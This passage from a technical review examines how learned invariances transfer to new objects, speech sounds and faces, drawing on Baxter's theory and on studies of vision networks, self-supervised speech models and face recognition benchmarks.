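A failure on photographs of solid objects is harder to interpret than a failure on rotated characters. Such photographs add the difficulties that Moses and Ullman identified, and researchers usually cannot tell which poses of which objects a large network has seen in training.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and networks pictures of three-dimensional models of 51 everyday objects, upright and turned, on a plain background. For each picture, the viewer chose between two names, so guessing would be right half the time. The vision networks had been trained on very large collections of pictures, in one case 3.6 billion.

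| Viewer | Turned objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Best of five vision networks | 70.1% |

Four of the five vision networks made no mistakes on upright objects, and the fifth made one. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, large models that handle both pictures and text, also did much worse when the objects were turned.

The test was biased against networks, because the researchers picked almost half of the turned pictures for having fooled another network, EfficientNet, and used its wrong answer as the second choice. On the turned pictures that EfficientNet had got right, the best of the five networks still scored only 82%, while people were right nearly every time. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of randomly chosen poses, so these failures were fairly common.

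When people saw a picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, their accuracy on turned objects fell to near that of the networks, although they made different mistakes. If recognising an object in an odd pose takes extra time, people may be doing something like the search for the right number of steps in the operator experiment, as well as using a quick, fixed recoding *f*.

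Gemini's result shows that a trained model can come close to people on this test, but not how. It may have learned a general rule about turning objects, or it may have seen these kinds of object from many angles. Tests from 2026 show that some difficulties with viewpoint remain, though neither of the two described here involves naming a single turned object. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models had to recognise a scene among four choices. GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same and 31% of the time when it changed, against 25% for guessing. When the researchers made the wrong choices less similar to the right one, its score on changed viewpoints rose to 55%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39% to 85%. So these two models could often match a scene across viewpoints when precise distances mattered less.

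The other test, *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), asked models about the rotation itself. Nine models with publicly available weights averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had turned. They averaged 39.2% at choosing roughly how far it had turned, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. This is a weakness in spatial reasoning, but it is not evidence against invariance, because a perfectly invariant representation would contain no information about the angle, and a model that relied on it would also fail this test.

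Naming an object and judging its pose can place conflicting demands on a network. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained convolutional networks to report both an object's category and its viewpoint, and left some combinations of the two out of the training set. Sharing one network between the two tasks helped with familiar combinations, but two separate networks did significantly better on new ones. In Baxter's terms, reporting the viewpoint belongs to a different environment, because it requires *f* to keep what the naming tasks allow it to discard.

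They also varied the number of combinations in the training set while keeping its size the same. With more combinations, the networks did better on combinations they had not seen and worse on those they had. This fits the control experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which changing the same five images in more varied ways made a network more invariant.

Training on many other objects can produce a representation that works better for new ones. Mathioulakis, Radevski and colleagues (2026) tested this on sorting 3D-printed objects in *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining*. They photographed 100 printed objects in someone's hand, from many angles, and generated 24 views of each object from its design file. A network turned every picture into a list of numbers, averaged the 24 lists for each object, and matched each photograph to the object with the closest average.

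DINOv2, a widely used network trained on unlabelled pictures, was right 61.8% of the time, against 1% for guessing. The researchers then trained it on 6,000 other objects to give similar representations to views of the same object about 30 degrees apart and different representations to different objects. Its accuracy on the 100 objects rose to 76.5%, without any training on them. An older network, ResNet-50, improved from 35.9% to 59.7%.

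This is one of the clearest signs that a learned tolerance to viewpoint can extend to new solid objects. However, the extra training also showed the networks what plain shapes look like against a workshop background, which could account for part of the gain. The system also has 24 views of each new object, so the test is not one-shot learning, and the photographers generally avoided angles that hid the objects' distinctive features.

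### Transformations that only some classes share

The same change can be harmless for one class and alter the identity of another, but all the experiments with artificial changes rely on the change being harmless for every class. Engineers often add mirror images to a training set, because a mirror image of a cat is still a cat. Zhou and colleagues found that doing this with their characters and traffic signs lowered accuracy. They suggest that reflection may change the identity of handwritten characters and the text on signs.

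Classes within a single environment can have different invariances. A "no entry" traffic sign looks the same in a mirror, but a sign requiring a left turn becomes one requiring a right turn. A network that learned to ignore reflection from "no entry" signs, and then ignored it for every other sign, would make dangerous mistakes. It is therefore sometimes right not to transfer an invariance, and a learner needs some evidence about which classes share it.

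The generator of Zhou and colleagues had a related problem. When they used it for every class of traffic sign instead of only the rare ones, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 78.5%. For photographs in ten broad categories, accuracy fell by less than one point. They think the generator is less likely to turn an image into a different class when the classes are broad. For example, a truck is still a truck in another colour, but a change of colour might matter a great deal on a road sign. They also point out that the generator cannot transfer changes specific to one class, which would need another method.

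A network can also learn an invariance that holds for every training class but not for later tasks. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto photographs and trained a network to name what each photograph showed, a task for which the objects were irrelevant. They then froze its representation and trained a new last layer to name the pasted objects. This layer picked the correct object out of ten 15% of the time. With a network trained on the same photographs without pasted objects, accuracy was 56%, although that network had never needed to recognise such objects either. The first network had learned to ignore them. Baxter's theorem excludes this situation by assuming that new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks, but a learner that has seen only the training tasks cannot check this assumption.

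## Speech recordings and speech models

Baxter's example for speech was a small time shift, which moves every part of a recording by the same amount, whatever the word. The other changes that leave a word the same, such as a different speaker, faster speech, another accent or background noise, affect some sounds more than others.

People who talk faster shorten their vowels more than their consonants, so speeding up a slow recording does not reproduce fast speech. It takes much less noise to hide a faint sound such as "f" than to hide a vowel, and no later processing can fully recover the hidden sound. Accents are harder still to handle, because they can change one word and leave a very similar one alone. Many people in the north of England use the same short vowel in "crass" and "grass", while most people in the south say "grass" with the long vowel of "father" and keep "crass" short. No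 rule based on sound alone could turn recordings of northern speakers into southern speech. It would need a list of the affected words, and the list would not cover new words.

### Sounds that overlap

Speech sounds also change each other. Researchers at Haskins Laboratories in the United States encountered this while working on a reading machine for the blind. According to *Perception of the Speech Code Revisited* (2016), by Fowler, Shankweiler and Studdert-Kennedy, the researchers assumed that any set of distinct sounds could stand in for the sounds of speech. But listeners repeatedly failed to learn the sound alphabets they were given.

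Alvin Liberman and colleagues explained the failure in *Perception of the Speech Code* (1967), using the syllables "dee" and "doo". The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies, known as formants, and a quick movement of the second formant at the start of the syllable helps listeners hear the "d". Listeners hear the same consonant in both syllables, although the second formant rises from about 2,200 to 2,600 hertz in "dee" and falls from about 1,200 to 700 hertz in "doo".

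The sound of a "d" changes with the vowel that follows because the speaker's mouth is already preparing for the vowel while making the "d", so one stretch of sound carries information about both. Liberman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, concluded that the cues to phonemes (the consonants and vowels that distinguish words) "vary with context", and that hearing them requires a special decoder. Researchers call this variation the lack-of-invariance problem.

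Vowels vary with the speaker too. Peterson and Barney (1952), in *Control Methods Used in a Study of the Vowels*, measured the formants of 76 men, women and children reading short words. The table gives the average first and second formants in hertz for four of the words.

| Word | Men | Women | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| heed | 270, 2,290 | 310, 2,790 | 370, 3,200 |
| had | 660, 1,720 | 860, 2,050 | 1,010, 2,320 |
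| hod | 730, 1,090 | 850, 1,220 | 1,030, 1,370 |
| hawed | 570, 840 | 590, 920 | 680, 1,060 |

The average formants of the children's "hawed" are much closer to those of the men's "hod" than to those of the men's "hawed". A recogniser that compared formants directly would confuse the two words, and individual speakers overlap more than these averages show.

### The search for constant cues

Some researchers thought that the cues were constant and that others had measured the wrong thing. In *Acoustic invariance in speech production*, Blumstein and Stevens (1979) looked at the balance of high and low frequencies at the moment when the lips or tongue release a consonant. They expected that, whatever the vowel, energy would be spread out and fall towards high frequencies for "b", be spread out and rise for "d", and bunch in the middle for "g". Templates based on these three shapes correctly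 classified about 85% of the consonants at the start of syllables from several speakers, compared with a third expected from guessing.

The templates worked less well in other languages. *A reconsideration of acoustic invariance for place of articulation* (1984) reports that they could not separate consonants made with the lips from those made with the tongue against the teeth in Malayalam, French and English. The researchers replaced them with a measure of how the balance of frequencies changes between the release and the start of the vowel, which correctly classified over 91% of the consonants. They designed this measure after the templates failed on these languages, so new languages would have been a stricter test. They also made artificial syllables in which the measure indicated one consonant and the formants another, and English-speaking listeners tended to hear the consonant that the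 measure indicated.

By then the two main groups looking for constant cues agreed that they lay in the first 20 to 40 milliseconds after the release (Kewley-Port and Luce, 1984), but disagreed about whether the cue was a fixed shape or a pattern of change. Other researchers doubted that there was a single cue. In *Stop-Consonant Recognition*, Dorman, Studdert-Kennedy and Raphael cut either the burst of noise at the release or the formant movement out of natural syllables with nine vowels. They concluded that both are cues, that one can substitute for the other, and that both depend on context.

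A third proposal is that the constant property is a relation between the frequencies at which the second formant starts and ends. In "dee" the formant starts at 2,200 hertz and ends at 2,600, and in "doo" it starts at 1,200 and ends at 700. The starts differ by 1,000 hertz and the ends by 1,900, so the start shifts about half as much as the end. Harvey Sussman and colleagues measured this ratio as a slope over many vowels and proposed that each consonant has its own. When Fowler tested the idea, the slopes identified "b", "d" and "g" almost perfectly. But calculating a slope takes several syllables, and a listener has to recognise a consonant from a single syllable. When Fowler used the two frequencies themselves, which a single syllable provides, success was only moderate.

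Fowler and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 1967 paper, now argue that consonants and vowels leave a signature that listeners can track, even though these sounds overlap in time. They acknowledge that most theorists still disagree. *Acoustic Theories of Speech Perception* (2023) describes a different theory, in which people store examples of the words they have heard and compare new speech with those examples. Under this theory, listeners need no constant cue to recognise a familiar word, but they would still need some way to recognise a word spoken by a child if they had heard it only once, from a man.

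Baxter's claim does not depend on whether the cues are constant. The representation *f* can be any function of the recording, including one that uses the vowel to interpret the consonant before it. If the cues are not constant, *f* has to be more complicated, and a learner probably needs more data to find it.

### Correcting for the vocal tract

Differences in vocal tract length between speakers affect speech in a fairly simple way. The vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end. It resonates at *c*/4*L*, 3*c*/4*L*, 5*c*/4*L* and so on, where *L* is its length and *c* is the speed of sound. A tract of 17.5 centimetres has resonances near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz, and one of 14.5 centimetres has them near 600, 1,800 and 3,000. Every resonance of the shorter tract is about 1.2 times as high. The same holds when the tongue changes the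 shape of the tube, as long as one speaker's tract is a scaled-down copy of the other's.

Vocal-tract length normalisation uses this rule to make speakers more alike:

1. The program stretches or compresses the frequencies of a recording by each of about a dozen factors, typically between 0.88 and 1.12.
2. It keeps the factor that makes the recording fit its models of speech sounds best.
3. It recognises the words in the adjusted recording.

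This is the speech version of Baxter's letter-straightening machine. It assumes that one factor per speaker is right for every sound, so the factor estimated from one word also applies to words the speaker has not said yet.

The vowel measurements partly support the assumption. Dividing all the children's frequencies in the table by 1.3 puts their "hawed" at about 523 and 815 hertz, close to the men's, and puts each of the other three words nearest to the men's version of the same word. But the scaling factor varies from vowel to vowel. Women's first formant is 1.30 times as high as men's in "had" but only 1.04 times as high in "hawed", partly because women's throats and mouths do not differ in size from men's by the same proportion.

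Lee and Rose (1998) found in *A frequency warping approach to speaker normalization* that frequency warping consistently cut the word error rate by 20% in recognising digit strings over the telephone. That was a useful gain from estimating one number per speaker, but most errors remained. Most current systems skip this step and learn from recordings of many speakers instead.

### Learning from recordings without transcripts

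Much of the recent evidence comes from self-supervised speech models, which learn from audio without transcripts. *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants* (Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) summarises how two of them, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, work. HuBERT's developers cut recordings into short frames and sort the frames into clusters of similar sounds. They then hide some frames and train the network to predict their clusters from the surrounding sound. Wav2vec 2.0 is similar, but it learns its list of sound types during training and has to pick the right one for a hidden frame from several options.

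To transcribe speech, researchers usually add an output layer that assigns a letter or phoneme to each frame, merge the repeats, and train on transcribed recordings. The self-supervised network corresponds to Baxter's *f* and the output layer to *g*, although researchers usually keep training *f* as well.

Nothing in the first stage indicates that two people have said the same word. Researchers use the ABX test to check whether the network still gives the two recordings similar representations. *fastabx* (2025) traces the test to matching tasks in experiments on human perception. In an example from *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), A is "dig", B is "dog", and X is "dig" from a different speaker. The network is correct if its representation of X is closer to A than to B. Each trial is a one-shot problem with two candidates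 that differ in a single sound, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

To measure the distance, researchers first stretch parts of one recording in time to line it up with the other. This removes much of the difference in speaking rate, so the test provides little evidence about whether the network can ignore rate by itself.

*MauBERT* (Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues, 2025) reports ABX tests in Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. The tests varied both the speaker and the neighbouring sounds, so a "d" before one vowel might have to match a "d" before another. The table gives error rates for the middle sound of each triplet.

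| Representation | Same speaker, same neighbours | Different speaker, same neighbours | Same speaker, neighbours may differ | Different speaker, neighbours may differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard acoustic features, no learning | 13.2% | 22.4% | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| HuBERT, trained on English only | 3.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| XEUS, trained on over 4,000 languages | 3.6% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
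| MauBERT | 3.0% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% |

Changing the speaker adds about nine points to the error of the unlearned features and only about one point to HuBERT's. HuBERT was trained only on English, so what it learned about differences between voices also applied to words in five languages outside its training data. This is good evidence for Baxter's claim about speech. It is stronger than a test on new English words would be, because English has only about 40 phonemes and a new English word is mostly a new arrangement of familiar sounds.

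Differences in the neighbouring sounds are a bigger problem. They add almost five points to HuBERT's error, and XEUS does no better, although it was trained on a thousand times as much data, including these five languages. MauBERT is a version of HuBERT that Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues trained further on 788 hours of speech in 55 other languages, with labels for the sounds. This roughly halves the added error. Tolerance of context can therefore also carry over to new languages, but here the models gained little of it without labels.

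The researchers chose each network's best layer using these same tests, which makes the error rates slightly too low. The recordings were also of people reading aloud, which is easier for the models than casual conversation, where people drop and blur sounds. On English and French, HuBERT's error across speakers was 6.2% for read speech and 12.5% for conversation, and MauBERT's was 5.8% and 11.9%.

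### Voice and speech sound inside the network

The ABX results could mean that a network discards the speaker's voice, or that it represents voices and speech sounds separately. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, found separate representations in networks trained to predict the next moments of a recording. For one network, they averaged the representations of each speaker over all sounds, and of each sound over all speakers, then found the directions in which each set of averages varied most. The 20 main speaker directions, each compared with its closest sound direction, scored only 0.13 on average, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones.

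If the directions are perpendicular, a program can delete the voice and leave the speech sound alone. For a representation *z* and a speaker direction *v* of length 1, Liu and colleagues compute

*z′* = *z* − (*z* · *v*)*v*,

where the dot stands for the inner product. For example, if *z* is (3, 4) and the first coordinate is the voice, so that *v* is (1, 0), then *z′* is (0, 4). A different speaker saying the same sound might give (7, 4), which also becomes (0, 4).

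In one study, researchers learned speaker directions from 251 people and removed them from recordings of 40 others. For the largest network, this raised a simple classifier's error in naming the speaker from 0.45% to 65.5%. The ABX error across speakers fell from 4.1% to 3.8% for that network and from 8.1% to 6.9% for a smaller one. The directions therefore worked for new speakers, but imperfectly, since random guessing among 40 people would be wrong 97.5% of the time. For a third network, subtracting the average of each recording worked slightly better than removing the directions.

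The training task for two of the three networks put less pressure on them to represent the speaker's voice. They had to distinguish the true next moment of a recording from false ones taken from the same speaker, so the voice could not help them choose.

In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), Mohamed, Liu and colleagues compared six networks and found that a simple classifier identified speech sounds better when the directions encoding the speaker were more nearly perpendicular to those encoding the sounds. Separating voices from sounds therefore seems to be part of what makes a representation good, though a correlation across six networks is weak evidence of causation.

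In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) found that directions for speech sounds in HuBERT, learned from 40 speakers, also worked for 40 others, while directions for voices did not. Learning the voice directions from 1,172 speakers helped only a little. To delete most of the voice information, they had to remove hundreds of dimensions, which eventually damaged the speech sound information too. They attribute the difference to English having a fixed list of sounds (39 in their data) while the list of speakers has no end, and they expect the same difficulty with faces.

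A representation that contains the speaker's voice is not invariant as a whole, but a simple output function can use the directions for speech sounds and ignore the rest, which is all Baxter's claim requires. If every task in the environment consisted of recognising a word, differences in voice would add nothing to Baxter's task-based distance.

The problem of neighbouring sounds may have a similar solution. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that networks represent the sounds before and after the current one in separate sets of directions. If so, the "d" in "dee" and the "d" in "doo" could share a component even though their recordings look so different. The ABX test compares whole representations, so it would count a difference in neighbouring sounds even if an output function could easily ignore it.

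### New languages and new sounds

A language new to a network can contain sounds the network has not heard, but these may still be combinations of familiar properties. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied 96 languages in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. The mouth does much the same for "d" and "t", but the vocal cords vibrate for "d" and not for "t". Subtracting the representation of "t" from that of "d" gives a direction for vibration, and adding this direction to the representation of "p" gives approximately that of "b". Scaling the direction varies the degree of vibration.

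Like the strokes that characters share, this regularity would help with new sounds even if no two speakers' voices differed in the same way. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues found a related pattern in a version of MauBERT that predicts properties such as vibration and tongue position. It got 95.6% of these properties right in the languages it was trained on and 92.4% in five others, but its accuracy in naming whole sounds fell from 82.4% to 66.7%, partly because one wrong property is enough to give the wrong sound.

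The hardest test uses click consonants, which most of the world's languages lack. Taguchi and colleagues trained seven self-supervised models to transcribe Gǀui and West ǃXoon, using about five hours of Gǀui recordings and an hour and a half of West ǃXoon. Gǀui, a language of Botswana with fewer than 1,000 fluent speakers, has 52 click consonants, and West ǃXoon, spoken in Botswana and Namibia, has 43. All the models made fewer errors on clicks than on other sounds. The best were two versions of HuBERT that had previously learned only from English recordings, which contain no click consonants.

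Clicks are also unusually easy for people to identify, so the models' success with them doesn't mean that every new sound will be easy. The training method matters more for Baxter's scheme. With one large multilingual model, the researchers also tried keeping the original network fixed and training only small added components and the output layer. In Gǀui, this nearly doubled the phoneme error rate. A fixed *f* with a newly learned *g* was therefore not enough for this model, even though the added components gave it more freedom than Baxter's scheme allows.

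Adjusting *f* requires little data and no transcripts. Over the five languages in the table and five others, HuBERT's average ABX error on whole triplets was 6.6% and MauBERT's was 5.5%. MauBERT's error fell to 4.8% after it trained on up to ten hours of unlabelled speech in each new language. With labels, the researchers reached an error rate in Wolof, a West African language for which they had less than two hours of speech, comparable to those in languages with far more data.

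### When an invariance erases a word

Languages differ in which changes in sound leave a word the same. Raising the pitch of "ma" doesn't change the word in English, but in Mandarin "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch and "scold" with a falling one. Pitch also differs between speakers, so a network trained to represent a word the same way for every speaker may lose some of the pitch differences that distinguish words.

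*SITA* (2026) describes this failure, in which training a network towards speaker invariance merges the tone variants of a word. Its solution is to train the network both to give the same word similar representations across speakers and to push apart the representations of words that differ only in tone. The second objective explicitly requires selectivity.

Noise raises the same problem. Taguchi and colleagues mention that video-conferencing tools sometimes suppress clicks as background noise. Removing a click leaves an English sentence unchanged but deletes a consonant from a Gǀui one. A representation that is invariant to what counts as noise in English is therefore wrong for Baxter's intended environment, which is all words in all languages.

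### Speakers whom systems recognise less well

Speech recognition is less accurate for some groups of people. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested commercial systems from five large technology companies. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers in the United States. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so it came from the sound of the words and not from vocabulary or grammar. Systems have since improved, but gaps remain in their underlying networks.

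Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) studied six speech networks on clean recordings of 951 people in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*. They trained a simple classifier to identify phonemes from each network's representations, using equal numbers of speakers from each group. The overall score is F1, which combines the share of a phoneme's instances that the classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right. The maximum is 1. The other columns give the percentage difference between the best and worst groups.

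| Network | Overall F1 | Men and women | Adults and children | Native, Latino and Asian speakers | White and African American speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, large | 0.91 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, large | 0.87 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Whisper, medium | 0.88 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 1.9% |

Native speakers of American English, adults and white speakers had the highest scores. The ethnicity scores in the last column are the least certain, because only 98 people had an ethnicity label. Small gaps in accuracy on single sounds grow over a word. If a system must get five sounds right in a row, 91% accuracy per sound gives 62% per word, and 87% gives 50%.

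Herron and colleagues tested which of two problems causes the gaps. A group's version of a phoneme might sit in a different place from everyone else's, for example if children's voices differed from adults' by a consistent change that the network had not learned to remove. Or it might sit in the same place but be more scattered. In the first case, a classifier trained only on children should do better on children. It did not, and training on a balanced mixture was almost always best, though adults did benefit from training on adults. Latino, Asian and native speakers showed signs of a consistent shift, but these were small and mostly in the early layers.

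Scatter, the distance between representations of the same phoneme repeated by one person, explained more. It was greater for children than for adults, and for African American than for white speakers. In the later layers, it was also greater for Latino and Asian speakers than for native speakers. Phonemes with more scatter were harder to classify.

This suggests that the networks have already removed most of the consistent difference between groups, including the part that vocal-tract normalisation would remove. It also explains why training a network to erase the speaker's identity in its later layers, a common way of trying to make recognition fairer, changed neither the scatter nor the gaps.

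Scatter can have several causes. Children may pronounce a sound less consistently, or the networks may have been trained on recordings of too few children to learn which details to ignore. The software that marks where each phoneme begins and ends may also make more errors for some groups. Herron and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained only on other languages showed the same gaps in English, so a lack of recordings of particular English dialects can't be the whole explanation. The question is still open.

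Speech disordered by, for example, a stroke or Parkinson's disease is a clearer case of transformations that speakers do not share. Green and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, collected at least 300 short phrases from each of 432 people. Systems trained on typical speech had a median word error rate of 31%. After further training on a person's own recordings, the median fell to 4.6%, and the personal systems outperformed human transcribers. Some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of phrase, but such a large improvement means that much of what makes each person hard to understand is consistent from word to word. A system can learn it from some of a person's words and apply it to others, as Baxter's argument requires, but must learn it separately for each speaker.

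## Face photographs and face recognition systems

Baxter's premise can hold only approximately for a turning head, but the approximation should be good because heads have similar shapes. Nearly all faces have two eyes above a nose above a mouth, in similar proportions. In *Viewpoint generalization in face recognition*, Edelman treats this similarity as the prerequisite for recognising a new face from a new angle. The similarity also makes people hard to tell apart. If all heads had exactly the same shape, turning would change every face by the same rule, but only skin, hair and colouring would distinguish one person from another.

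### One photograph of a new face

In the 1990s, several researchers wrote programs that learned from known faces how the image of a new face would change with viewing conditions. One program from Edelman's laboratory used the fine detail in a photograph to estimate those conditions. It then undid their effect with a transformation specific to faces and identified the person from the coarse pattern that remained.

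Duvdevani-Bar, Edelman and colleagues (1998), in *A similarity-based method for the generalization of face recognition*, described a program that never estimates the angle. They had photographs of 28 people, each taken from five angles 17 degrees apart and with three expressions. Ten people served as reference faces and the other 18 as new faces. The method works as follows:

1. The program converts each photograph into 510 numbers, which record how strongly light and dark alternate at different places, sizes and directions.
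2. For each reference person, it trains a module on all 15 photographs of that person. The module's output is close to 1 for that person, and it falls as a face looks less like them.
3. Given one photograph of a new person, facing forward with a neutral expression, the program runs all ten modules and stores the ten outputs.
4. To identify a later photograph, it runs the modules again, multiplies the ten outputs by each stored list and adds up the products. It picks the person whose list gives the highest total.

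Suppose there are three reference faces. Anna's front view gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Beth's gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). When Anna turns her head, her outputs might become (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The program multiplies these by the matching numbers in each stored list and adds the products, which gives 0.41 for Anna and 0.26 for Beth, so it picks Anna. The method works because turning her head changes Anna's resemblance to the reference people only a little, provided the modules have learned what those people look like with their heads turned.

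In Baxter's terms, the ten modules are *f* and the stored list is a *g* learned from one example. The table gives the error rates on the 18 new people, averaged over the three expressions. Guessing would be wrong 94% of the time.

| Position of the head | Errors |
|---|---|
| 34 degrees to one side | 54% |
| 17 degrees to the same side | 17% |
| Facing forward | 4% |
| 17 degrees to the other side | 31% |
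| 34 degrees to the other side | 48% |

The average error rate was 31%, or 33% without the 18 photographs that the program had already seen. Changing only the expression caused one error in 18 for each new expression, so nearly all the difficulty came from the turn of the head.

Duvdevani-Bar and colleagues also trained a standard network on the same single photographs without any reference faces, and it was wrong 47% of the time. Learning how ten other people's faces change therefore removed about a third of the errors. The program's error rate was 8% when it chose among three people instead of 18. People were wrong about 3% of the time in a similar test that varied only the angle, but they had seen far more than ten faces.

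The scoring rule may have made the program somewhat less accurate. Suppose a third new person, Carla, looks a little like all three reference faces, and her list is (0.7, 0.6, 0.6). Her total for the photograph of Anna is 0.65, which is higher than Anna's own. The program will tend to match other people's photographs to a face with large outputs throughout, and nothing in the described method corrects for this.

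### Whether faces turn alike

That experiment used only faces, both as references and as new images, so it couldn't show whether the program needed faces in particular. Leibo, Liao and colleagues tested this in simulations in *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* (2015). Their program stored templates of a set of objects, as in the theory of Anselmi and colleagues, and described a new image by one pooled number for each stored object.

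The program received one view of an unfamiliar object and had to tell other views of it from views of different objects. For shifts of position, the objects it had seen before did not have to resemble the new ones. Random grey noise worked as well as faces for recognising shifted faces, and faces also worked for recognising shifted noise, as the theory predicts.

The result was different when objects turned in depth. The test used 40 computer-generated heads, 20 cone-shaped objects with bumps in different places, and 20 objects made of a pyramid between two walls. Stored examples of how heads look as they turn helped the program recognise new heads, and the same was true of cones and of pyramids. Stored examples of a different kind of object gave no advantage over comparing pixels.

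The heads in this simulation had no skin texture, and all came from the same modelling software. Real heads have hair, glasses and expressions, whose appearance also changes with the angle, so the simulation probably makes faces look more alike than they are.

Leibo and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how similarly two objects change. If *A*ᵢ is frame *i* of a video of object *A* turning, and *B*ᵢ is the matching frame for object *B*, then

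ψ(*A*, *B*) = the average over *i* of ⟨|*A*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ₊₁|, |*B*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ₊₁|⟩.

The differences between frames show which pixels changed, and the inner product is large if the same pixels changed in both videos. Suppose each frame is a strip of four pixels. If one step of the turn changes the first two pixels of both *A* and *B* by 1, the inner product is 2. If it changes the first two pixels of *A* and the last two of *B*, the inner product is 0.

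Faces had the highest average ψ of all the natural categories tested. Chairs scored very low, and bent-wire shapes scored lowest. But the measure is crude because it records where an image changes, not whether the pixels get lighter or darker, so two objects that change in opposite ways can still get a high score. Thin wires also cover few pixels, which may lower their score however they turn.

A simulated learner then met objects one at a time and put each into the group whose members changed most like it, or started a new group if none was similar enough. In one run, only 16 of the 156 objects were faces. No face ended up in a group of its own, whereas 44% of the chairs and 64% of the animals did. Templates from the face group matched faces across angles better than all the templates together. Templates from any group worked about equally well for telling cars from aeroplanes.

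Adding more kinds of object to the training set can therefore make a representation worse. In Baxter's theory, training on many tasks helps, but only if one *f* can work well for all of them. For learning a representation that stays the same as a head turns, faces are a better training environment than objects in general. Leibo and colleagues propose that this is why the brain has regions that respond mainly to faces.

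### Training on some people and testing on others

Modern face recognition systems rely on the same assumption but use far more data. A program finds the face in a photograph and moves it to a standard position, as Baxter's machine would straighten a letter. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called an embedding. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the program computes a similarity score from their embeddings and treats them as a match if the score reaches a threshold.

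Developers can train the network to name the people in a large collection of labelled photographs and then discard the final layer, as Baxter suggested doing with the postal-code network. DeepFace, which Facebook researchers published in 2014, learned from about four million photographs of some 4,000 people. The network must then work for people who were not in the collection. When someone registers with a bank or a border agency, the system only stores the embedding of one photograph. In Baxter's terms, the network is *f*, and *g* consists of the stored embedding and a threshold that is the same for everyone. The set *G* is about as small as Baxter thought it must be for faces.

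DeepFace is also good evidence that Baxter's bound on the number of training tasks is much too pessimistic for faces. It had more than 120 million adjustable weights, and the bound would require a number of people proportional to that, far more than the 4,000 DeepFace was trained on. Yet it was 97.35% accurate at judging whether two pictures from a separate collection of news photographs showed the same person.

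The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large public tests of face recognition systems. Developers submit their programs, and NIST tests them on photographs that it keeps secret. A program makes a missed match when it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person, and a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person. Raising the threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so either error rate is hard to interpret without the other.

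Neurotechnology, a company that sells recognition software, quoted NIST's results for police mugshots in early 2025. With thresholds that accepted one in 100,000 pairs of different people of the same sex as matches, the best program missed 0.20% of true matches, and the median across developers was 0.44%. At that false match rate, a search through a million people of the same sex would produce about ten false matches, so systems that search large databases need stricter thresholds.

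Such searches have also become accurate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) found that the best programs had miss rates approaching 0.1% when searching for mugshots in a database of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, reports that its latest program made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches matching visa and border photographs.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, illustrates the change with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them. One gave the pair a score that 48% of pairs of different people would equal or exceed. Programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

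These tests support Baxter's claim at a scale that nobody has reached with characters. The networks were never trained on the people in the tests, yet they recognise almost all of them from one photograph. However, NIST attributes the low error rates to cooperative subjects, photographed with an attendant present. Mugshots vary in only a few of the ways that Baxter's claim covers, so photographs taken elsewhere are a harder test.

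### Outside the standard photograph

Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which systems should work. The head should be turned or tipped by no more than 5 degrees and tilted by no more than 8. Limits also apply to blur, lighting, expression, resolution and anything that hides the face.

Leading programs can work far outside this range. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and searched for it using other photographs of himself. Around 2023, programs ranked the portrait first for a picture from 2007 with his head turned 50 degrees, one from 2014 with his head turned 60 degrees, and one from 2008 in sunglasses. In the 2026 version of the test, they ranked it first for a full profile from 2014. The programs still failed on some photographs, and for one of them the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates.

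Grother chose the photographs, they show only one man, and some pictures of him are probably online, where developers could have collected them for training. The demonstration therefore shows that such matches are possible, but not how often they occur. Still, the match between a profile and a front view is striking given Moses and Ullman's theorem. The programs must have learned from other people's faces either how the two views usually correspond or which details, such as those of the skin, are visible in both.

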